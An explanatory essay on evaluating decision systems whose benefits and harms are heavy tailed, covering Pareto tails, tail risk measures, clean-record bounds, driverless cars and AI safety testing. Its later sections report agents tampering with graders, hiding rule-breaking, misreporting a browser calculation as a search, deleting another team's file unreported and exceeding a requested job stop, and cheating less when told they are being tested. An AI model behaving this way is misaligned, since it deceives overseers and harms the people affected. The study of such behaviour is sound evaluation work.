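# Evaluating decision systems when both benefits and harms are heavy tailed

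## Why averages mislead when a few cases carry most of the value

Evaluating a decision system means estimating how much good and harm it will do once people rely on it. The system might be a trading algorithm, a rule for sorting emergency patients, or an AI agent (a program that takes its own actions to carry out tasks). An evaluator usually runs the system on a sample of cases, scores each one and reports the average. This works well when the cases matter about equally, but badly when a few matter enormously and the rest very little, because the system's value then depends on cases that a sample of ordinary size will probably miss.

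Averages can mislead about benefits and harms at once. A system can produce nearly all its benefit in a few successes and nearly all its harm in a few disasters, and a sample that includes one may miss the other. Ordinary testing practice takes little account of this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI evaluation reports average performance, and that an excellent average is compatible with rare, severe failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, object that standard benchmarks for agents sample a read-only lookup as often as an irreversible payment.

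How far an average can mislead depends on how quickly large outcomes become rare, and statisticians have a precise vocabulary for that.

### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

Human height is the standard example of a quantity whose average is informative. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and most men are within 10 inches of that (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*). Wealth, by contrast, differs between people by orders of magnitude, and losses from disasters vary in the same way. *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011) compares records for height with records for disaster losses. Someone whose tallest acquaintance is 2 meters tall may one day meet a taller person, but not one of 4 meters. The costliest hurricane in US history before 2005 was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, and Katrina, which broke that record,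 cost $91 billion.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) compares how extreme totals arise for height and for wealth, which is heavy tailed. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 meters, most probably both are unusually tall, at about 2.05 meters each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000, so one person holds nearly all of it.

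The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values, where P(X > x) is the probability that an outcome X is larger than x. Under an exponential distribution, that probability falls by the same factor with every step of fixed size, so it might halve with every extra 10 units. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution, meaning that the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) grows without limit for every positive μ. Other fields use "fat-tailed", "long-tailed" or "power-law" for the same thing or for something narrower, and Nair and colleagues warn that one name can mean different things in different communities.

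The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. It has a minimum value m, and above that minimum

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x multiplies P(X > x) by 2^(−α), whatever the value of x. At α = 1.2 that factor is 0.44, so a loss above one million has a 44 percent chance of exceeding two million, and a loss above one billion has the same chance of exceeding two billion. At α = 1.5 the chance is 35 percent. Many real quantities follow this pattern only far out in the tail, where P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α) for some constant C, but they also have a tail index. Some heavy-tailed distributions do not have one, such as the lognormal, a common model for insurance claims, whose tail declines more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power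 of x.

Taleb's point about totals can be checked with numbers. A Gaussian quantity (one that follows the bell curve) has a 0.00135 chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean. Two such outcomes in a row have a chance of about 1.8 in a million, while a single outcome beyond six standard deviations has a chance of about one in a billion. A Pareto quantity with α = 1.5 has a similar chance, 0.001, of exceeding 100 times the minimum, and two such outcomes in a row have a chance of one in a million. But a single outcome above 200 times the minimum has a chance of about 350 in a million.

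Below, the Pareto distribution describes severity, meaning the size of a gain or loss once it occurs, not how often it occurs. A test that only counts failures measures frequency, so it can't distinguish two systems that fail equally often, even if one does a thousand times as much damage as the other.

### Which averages exist

A distribution with a heavy enough tail has no finite average. We can see why by splitting the possible outcomes into bands, each running from some amount to double that amount. In a power-law tail with exponent α, moving up one band doubles the size of the outcomes and multiplies their probability by 2^(−α), so each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. For a Pareto distribution with minimum value m, the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is exactly 1, every band contributes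 the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If α is below 1, each band contributes more than the one below it, and the sum again grows without limit.

The same argument applies to the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is used to calculate the usual margins of error. Squaring makes each band contribute 2^(2−α) times as much as the last, so the variance is infinite unless α is above 2. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state that for the Pareto distribution the nth moment, the average of the quantity's nth power, is infinite exactly when α ≤ n. When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, there is therefore a finite mean to estimate, but the variance is infinite.

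Chen and Wang point out that any finite sample has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean, so the practical issue is whether that average settles down as data accumulate. To see this, Cooke and colleagues suggest dividing 1 by random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which produces a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The running average of the results tends to drift upward without settling. Nobody can lose more money than exists, so an analyst can restore a finite mean by capping the largest possible loss, but the answer may then depend heavily on where the cap goes.

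Values of α this low appear in a good deal of published loss data. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. Gains can also have tails this heavy, and they cite a finding of tail indices below 1 for the financial returns on some technological innovations. Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models matter, so the list is weak evidence of how common such tails are. But it does show that a tail index between 1 and 2 is not an extremely pessimistic assumption.

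### How slowly a sample mean settles

For a quantity with finite variance, the typical error of a sample mean shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, like n^(−(1−1/α)).

The exponent comes from the largest observation. In n draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the largest is typically near the value x that one draw in n exceeds. The probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = m·n^(1/α). When α is below 2, this one draw is about as large as the random error in the whole total. Dividing by n gives an error in the mean of order n^(1/α − 1), the rate above. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives the matching law for stable distributions, which sums of very heavy-tailed quantities approach. For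 these distributions, the average deviation of a sum grows exactly as n^(1/α).

The error of the mean falls as the cube root of n at α = 1.5 and as the sixth root at α = 1.2, so halving it takes 8 times the data at α = 1.5 and 64 times at α = 1.2. Averaging 30 Gaussian observations removes about four-fifths of the error in a single one. The same improvement takes about 160 observations at α = 1.5 and 27,000 at α = 1.2.

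Even that is somewhat optimistic for small samples, because the Pareto distribution approaches its long-run rate slowly. Taleb's table of early convergence rates implies that averaging 100 draws at α = 1.5 leaves about 29 percent of the error of a single draw, compared with 22 percent at the long-run rate and 10 percent for a Gaussian sample. Taleb also claims that a Pareto quantity with α ≈ 1.14 needs over a billion times as many observations as a Gaussian one, but this looks too high. His own definition of the convergence rate implies that a few million observations would match 30 Gaussian ones.

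When α is between 1 and 2, the sample average still converges to the mean, although Cooke and colleagues write that it does not, however many samples one takes. *A tail-regression estimator for heavy-tailed distributions of known tail indices* (2019) sets out the standard result that the law of large numbers still holds when the mean is finite and the variance is not, but that the usual standard error can no longer supply a confidence interval. An evaluator can still compute one, because every sample has a finite variance, but it will mean very little.

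### Why the typical sample comes in low

Slow convergence is a bigger problem when only the upper tail is heavy, because the errors are then lopsided. A few enormous values contribute much of the true mean, and most samples contain too few of them. Most sample means therefore fall below the true mean, and a few land far above it. The errors average out across all possible samples, but an evaluator with only one sample will usually underestimate the mean.

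Samples from a distribution with a heavy right tail usually underestimate its mean, and the effect is strongest for single draws. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, 81 percent of draws fall below the mean, and at α = 1.2, 88 percent do. Larger samples reduce the effect without removing it. In *Yep, We're Skewed*, Fleming (2008) simulated claims from a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation was ten times its mean. The most likely sample average was 85 percent of the true mean with 500 claims and 96 percent with 10,000. That lognormal has a finite variance, so as samples grow, the shortfall should eventually be larger for a Pareto distribution with α below 2.

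A very large loss looks like an outlier, so people are under pressure to discount it, which makes the average even more misleading. Cooke and colleagues report that the actuaries who set rates for the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the 2005 results, the year of Hurricane Katrina, a weight of 1 percent in their historical average so that one year would not overwhelm the rest.

When both benefits and harms are heavy tailed, a test usually understates both the rare gains and the rare harms. These errors push the estimated net value in opposite directions, but they may not cancel. The error is usually larger on the side with the rarer and heavier tail.

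### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes a long series of independent decisions whose outcomes are measured in dollars or any other unit that can be added up.

| Outcome | How often | Severity | Mean severity | Contribution per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | almost every decision | about 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Large gain | 1 in 1,000 | Pareto, minimum 1,000, α = 1.5 | 3,000 | +3 |
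| Large harm | 1 in 100,000 | Pareto, minimum 50,000, α = 1.2 | 300,000 | −3 |

The expected net value (the probability-weighted average of gains minus losses) is 1 + 3 − 3 = +1 per decision. The agent is worth having if that average is what matters, though not by a wide margin.

Ordinary decisions make up nearly all of the agent's work but supply a quarter of its gross benefit. Within the benefit tail, the distribution of the largest gains, half of the expected value comes from gains above 4,000, which occur once in 8,000 decisions. The harm tail is more extreme, with half of the expected harm coming from losses above 1.6 million, which occur about once in 6.4 million decisions. These losses account for 1.5 units of expected harm per decision, more than the agent's entire net value.

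Suppose an evaluator runs a trial of 10,000 decisions. It will contain around ten large gains, enough to give some idea of the benefit tail, but about nine in ten such trials will contain no large harm. Trials without one average about +4 per decision, four times the true figure. (Their median is lower, a little above +3, because the sample of gains also tends to come in low.) In the remaining trials, a large harm lowers the result by at least 5 units per decision, and by 30 on average. Hardly any trial gives a figure near +1. The evaluator will conclude that the agent is either excellent or disastrous, depending on whether the trial happened to include an event that occurs about once in 100,000 decisions.

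### Heavy tails have to be shown

Real AI systems have heavy-tailed benefits and harms. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems each matter more than a great many routine answers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes reported incidents growing in severity, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

Trout and colleagues, who write about insuring AI agents, call this a sign of thickening tails. That is a reasonable worry, but a rising worst case is much weaker evidence than a measured tail index. It could also come from more people using the systems for more serious things. Public incident records do not settle the question either. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes MIT data on about 1,500 incidents, but the data record severity as ordinal ratings. A 4 is worse than a 2, but the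 ratings don't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a theoretical mechanism for heavy tails, in which random fluctuations near a critical threshold tip a system into sudden large changes. This explains how AI harms could become heavy-tailed, but it does not establish that any particular system's harms are.

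Estimating α from data has its own methods and pitfalls, but any conclusion that rests on a heavy tail first needs such an estimate or a strong argument in place of one. Nair and colleagues describe how researchers in several sciences found a heavy tail, declared it universal, and later discovered that flawed statistics had produced some of the findings. Early claims that the internet graph and the power network were heavy-tailed did not survive better analysis. Even closely related losses can have different tails. Cooke and colleagues found that US flood claims, adjusted for local income, look like data with infinite variance, while US crop losses look like data with finite variance.

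The choice of score can determine whether an evaluation reflects the size of rare harms. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail. Taleb makes the same point about measures of how well forecasters' probabilities match events, which are thin-tailed whatever is being forecast. Accuracy is therefore easy to estimate, with a margin of error of at most about one percentage point for 10,000 independent test cases. But if accuracy means the share of decisions that avoid a large harm, the invented agent scores 99.999 percent, and would still do so if its average large harm were 3 million units instead of 300,000.

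## Choosing what to count as a benefit, a harm and a result

The accuracy score failed on the invented agent because it treated every decision as either a success or a failure. Evaluators make choices like this before testing starts. They decide what unit to count, how to scale severity, what baseline to compare against, and how to treat gains that a cautious system passes up. Each choice can reverse the evaluation's conclusion even when the system's behavior stays the same.

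### Units and severity scales

Results can be counted per answer, per task, per user or per year of use. In the running example, a large harm occurs once in 100,000 decisions. If each user relies on the agent for 2,000 decisions a year, about 2 percent of users suffer a large harm within the year, and one user in a hundred loses more than about 88,000 units. The figure per decision is useful to someone handing over one more decision, and the yearly figure is useful to an insurer.

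Published tests also leave open whether to count runs or actions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. So 8 percent of runs included an unauthorized action, and the agents took about one such action for every six runs. Unauthorized actions would be a far smaller share of everything the agents did, since a run contains many actions.

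Some harms do not show up in a system's outputs. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. An evaluator can check facts from the output alone, but needs studies of users to find out whether people believe a falsehood, and studies of the wider system to find out how it spreads.

The severity scale matters even more when harms are heavy tailed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 incidents of misbehaving AI agents, taken from users' unverified public posts. Of these, 40.7 percent are rated "negligible", 38.1 percent "minor", 17.1 percent "significant" and 3.4 percent "severe". The severe incidents' share of the total harm depends on the numbers an evaluator assigns to these ratings. It is 7 percent if the four levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, 61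 percent if each level counts ten times as much as the one below, and 95 percent if each counts a hundred times as much.

The top level also covers any "irreversible or critical harm", however large, so losing a folder of photographs could get the same rating as ruining a company. Where possible, an evaluator should record severity as an amount with no fixed maximum, such as money, working hours or number of injuries.

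Evaluators also need to decide whose losses a scale counts. Weidinger and colleagues describe how regulators once judged a car's "crashworthiness" without considering people outside it, and how Europe later widened the term to cover pedestrians and cyclists. A car that does well under the old definition can do badly under the new one.

### Baselines and missed gains

Gains and harms depend on what would have happened otherwise. The invented agent produces 4 units of gain and 3 of harm per decision, a net value of +1 compared with doing nothing. If a human professional doing the same job produces 4 units of gain and 2 of harm, replacing that person with the agent loses 1 unit of net value per decision.

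An evaluator can easily mix the two baselines by accident, counting all the good the agent does but only the harm beyond what a human would cause. That gives 4 − 1 = +3, which is higher than the result of using either baseline consistently. The baseline should be what people would actually do without the system, and it has to be the same for gains and harms.

A system does no harm by refusing a request, but it may give up a benefit. Anthropic reports that, on coding tests related to cybersecurity, its Claude Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more requests that it should accept. Sonnet 5 is plainly better if only harms count, but if missed benefits count too, the comparison depends on what the refused work was worth.

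This can matter a lot when the gains are heavy tailed, because a filter that blocks unusual requests may block the rare valuable ones. Suppose a filter halves the invented agent's expected harm, from 3 units to 1.5, but also stops 60 percent of its large gains. The gains fall from 4 units to 2.2, so the net value falls from +1 to +0.7. An evaluator who records only harm would see that the filter halves it and would recommend the filter.

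### Separate records for gains and harms

These problems are easier to handle with two records, one for gains and one for harms, each showing how often large outcomes occur and how large they are. A single record of net results loses information whenever it subtracts a harm from a gain. If a task earns its user 60,000 units and costs somebody else 60,000, the entry is zero, the same as for a task that had no effect.

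The evidence behind the two records will usually differ as well. An evaluator usually learns something about the benefit tail from a trial of the invented agent but almost nothing about the harm tail, and a combined figure hides that difference. Keeping two records can also show that a system improved on both sides. Anthropic reports reckless actions and excessive refusals separately for its Opus 4.8 model, and both fell substantially compared with Opus 4.7. A drop in reckless actions alone could have meant that the model did less.

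The main objection to keeping separate records of gains and harms is that an evaluator may count the same consequence twice. In the filter example, missed gains of 1.8 units per decision have already reduced the gains record from 4 to 2.2. An evaluator who also enters them as a harm gets 2.2 − 1.5 − 1.8 = −1.1 and rejects the system, although its correct net benefit is 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7. Entering each consequence once, on one side and against one baseline, prevents this error.

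Excess caution is harder to rule out. A committee that reads a page of nothing but disasters may reject a system before anyone looks at its gains, and bookkeeping can't prevent that. Separate records can also hide when large gains and large harms come from the same bold actions, in which case nobody can remove the harms and keep the gains. Each entry should therefore identify the case it came from, so that the evaluator can recombine the two sides for the final decision. With those precautions, separate records seem clearly better, because an evaluator can combine two records later but can't recover them from a net figure.

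### Four ways to summarize the losses

The same summaries work for either record. For harms, let L be the loss in one case, with L = 0 if no harm occurs.

The mean weights each loss in proportion to its size, but a thousand small losses can produce the same mean as one enormous loss.

A quantile of the loss L, called value at risk in finance, is the amount that a stated share of cases does not exceed. The 99% quantile is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least 0.99, so the worst 1% of cases begins there. It does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. For the invented agent, the 99% and 99.99% quantiles of harm per decision are both zero, because large harms occur in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions.

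An exceedance curve plots the probability that a loss exceeds x, P(L > x), against x. The invented agent causes a loss above 1 million about once in 3.6 million decisions, and a loss above 10 million about once in 58 million. When both axes are logarithmic, a power-law tail is a straight line with slope −α. The curve contains far more information than a single number, but it may not rank two systems, because their curves cross if one has more moderate losses and the other has more extreme ones.

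Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases. At level p, with VaR(u) for the quantile at level u,

ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

All of the invented agent's large harms fall within its worst 1% of decisions. They average 3 units over all decisions, so its expected shortfall at the 99% level is 3/0.01 = 300.

Here are two hypothetical systems, each with 10,000 decisions that represent its long-run behavior exactly.

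| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with no loss | 1,800 | 9,800 |
| Decisions losing 10 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Decisions losing 100 | 200 | 199 |
| Decisions losing 80,100 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean loss | 10 | 10 |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 100 | 900 |

System A regularly causes small losses. System B causes little harm except in one decision in 10,000, which accounts for four-fifths of its total loss. The two systems have the same mean loss and the same 99% quantile, but B's expected shortfall at the 99% level is nine times A's. The gap depends on the level, and over the worst 0.1% of decisions, expected shortfall is still 100 for A but 8,100 for B. An evaluator should therefore choose the level before seeing the results, or report several.

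Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean loss is, which for a power-law tail happens when the tail index α is 1 or less. When α is above 1 and the quantile lies in a Pareto tail, expected shortfall equals the quantile multiplied by α/(α − 1). The multiplier is 3 at α = 1.5, 6 at α = 1.2 and 21 at α = 1.05, so when α is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes expected shortfall. Quantiles and exceedance probabilities are always finite. If the mean is infinite, as it may be for cyber losses, an evaluator would have to rely on them or justify a cap on the largest loss.

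### Why the best-aligned model could carry the most risk

In April 2026 Anthropic published two assessments of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The system card, its general report on the model's abilities and safety, described Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far (roughly, the one that behaves most as its developers intend), but also as the model likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this admission as one of the most important sentences in the card. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses milder wording, and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

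The two descriptions are compatible because alignment mostly concerns how often a model misbehaves, while risk also depends on what happens when it does. Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also makes it better at getting around restrictions. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes how the model's reliability led staff to use it more broadly, often with more access and less human involvement. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a careless novice but may put clients in greater danger because people trust the guide with harder routes, where accidents can be worse.

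The argument can be written as a product:

expected harm per year = frequency × severity × exposure,

where frequency is harmful failures per use, severity is the average loss per failure, and exposure is the number of uses per year. In the risk update, Anthropic splits frequency further, into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Better alignment lowers the chance of an attempt, while greater capability can raise the chance of success.

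Suppose a new model fails half as often per use as the old one, but its average failure does three times as much harm and people use it four times as much. Its expected yearly harm is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 times as high. Wider use multiplies the gains as well, so the factor of four is not in itself a reason to prefer the old model. Harm per use is a fairer comparison, and it is 1.5 times as high. If severity has no finite mean, expected harm is not finite either, but we can still calculate the expected number of losses above any amount x by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate and by the probability that a failure causes a loss greater than x.

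Anthropic's published figures on concealment are all frequencies, but they use different units. According to the system card, earlier versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in under 0.001 percent of interactions, and clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The risk update gives a figure of under 0.0002 percent of completions, which are single outputs, and includes both attempts to hide such actions and dishonesty about them. A transcript can contain many completions, so these figures cannot be compared directly.

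The severity of failures needs to be recorded separately from their number. In one incident described in the system card, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs, including other users' jobs. A count of failed tasks would include this as one failure, the same as a misnamed file.

The risk ratings are Anthropic's own judgments, and nobody has measured the three factors well enough to multiply them. But the reasoning is sound, and Anthropic acted on it by limiting exposure. It decided against general release because of the model's capabilities, and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

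### What a cheating rate leaves out

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scores range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

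These scores measure how often agents cheat. In one of the runs Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A cheating rate counts that run the same as one in which an agent games a score and damages nothing. The highest rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash's, is about 78 times the lowest, GPT-6.2 Astra's. Astra would therefore do more expected harm per run if its average cheat did more than 78 times as much damage as Flash's. There is no particular reason to think it does, but we can't rule it out from the rates alone. The rates don't measure gains either, so an agent that failed every task without cheating would score zero, the best possible score.

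One defense of using the cheating rate is that small offenses predict large ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. A high rate is therefore a good reason for concern, but a low rate is only weakly reassuring. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in cheating rates as models became more capable. It warned that the consequences could grow even at a constant rate, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

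A model's cheating rate also depends on the test scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test, where the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different, unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. In one scenario built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. These benchmark results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a cheating rate measured in one set of tests may differ a good deal from the model's rate in use.

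## What a trial without a disaster shows

About nine in ten trials of the invented agent, each covering 10,000 decisions, will include no large harm. A clean record is a trial or period of use in which the harm in question never occurred. It puts an upper limit on how common the harm can be, but that limit is often too high to settle whether the system is worth using.

### The rule of three

Suppose each case independently has a probability p of causing the harm. The chance that n cases in a row avoid it is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean record becomes less likely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would give one less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

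(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n independent cases without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above about 3 percent with 95% confidence.

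After a trial of 10,000 decisions with no large harms, the upper bound on the invented agent's rate of large harms is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one large harm needs about 300,000 decisions.

Large harms average 300,000 units, so at the upper bound they would reduce net value by 90 units per decision, compared with gains of 4. A trial of 10,000 decisions without a large harm is therefore compatible with a net value anywhere from +4 to −86 units per decision. The agent would break even at one large harm in 75,000 decisions, and lowering the upper bound to that rate would take 225,000 decisions without one. This agent is better than break-even, but a rule that required such a record would still reject it about 90 percent of the time.

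These figures are based on a known average severity, but a trial with no losses provides no information about how large losses are. The bound is also the same for every kind of event that did not occur. Losses above 1.6 million account for half of the agent's expected harm, and a bound of 3 in 10,000 is about 1,900 times their true rate.

People sometimes use 3/n as an estimate of the rate, which causes other problems. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the overestimate grows when analysts combine several bounds. For example, an evaluator who looks for ten kinds of harm, finds none and adds the ten bounds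 gets 30/n, although the same trial bounds their combined rate at 3/n. Comparisons can also mislead, because a system with 1,000 clean tests gets a bound 100 times as high as one with 100,000, even if the two are equally safe.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful example because the worst harms are rare, miles are easy to count, and there is a human rate to compare with. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

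A self-driving fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with a death rate near the human level would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20 percent. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show, at the same 5 percent level, that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

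Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, has now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in the five areas it analyzed. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury. The published differences imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and about 3 serious or fatal crashes, compared with 58.

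Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this wide, but a poor benchmark could exaggerate them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing list post, the safety researcher Phil Koopman warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Still, a benchmark error would have to be very large to account for all of an 82 percent reduction.

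The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths. Waymo's serious crashes could include zero to three fatal ones, so the published totals can't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. One death would raise the distance needed to show that they match the human rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

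Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but that is an extrapolation from one level of severity to another. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Clean records from single cities need particular care. Waymo (2026) reported that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles that its cars had covered in Atlanta by the end of March, and its cars had none. If crashes are independent, the chance of seeing none when 1.2 are expected is e^(−1.2), or 30 percent. A driver no better than the average human would therefore match Waymo's Atlanta record three times in ten. The figures through June show how much the same result can differ in strength:

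| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |

Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction for all three areas. In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence by itself. In Atlanta, Waymo's record in other cities and its much larger sample of minor crashes are better reasons to expect fewer serious crashes.

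### Replaying past conversations

AI developers can collect test cases much faster than a taxi company, because they can rerun old conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then measure how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of undesired behavior, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with its forecasts.

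*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. The median error was 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI's summary describes the worst errors as "roughly 10x larger", but the full paper contains one of 21-fold. That error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents the result as a web search. The team forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. The team had registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance and revised them after the release, but before looking at the outcomes.

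A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behavior would stay at the previous model's rate, did about as well as the simulation overall. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviors and had a slightly better average score. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The invented agent's large harms would be just frequent enough to measure, but losses above 1.6 million, which occur once in 6.4 million decisions, would be far too rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90 percent of the time. They suggest importance sampling, which means oversampling the risky conversations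 and then correcting for the oversampling.

New kinds of misbehavior have to be more common still to be detected, since an audit may overlook a single instance. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will catch a new behavior if it occurs at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. Allowing for up to ten new behaviors, they calculate that a clean audit rules out rates above about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which applies when one instance is enough for detection, would have given 1 in 233,000.

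### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Software engineers reached similar conclusions about systems that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the program, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

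Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for programs that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a program receives one input a month in real use, but each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. Flight-control software does not qualify, because it handles ten or more inputs per second. Many AI agents might, since developers can run many copies in parallel. Testing the invented agent on the 300,000 decisions needed may well be feasible if the developer can simulate them realistically. But somebody also has to check the results, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

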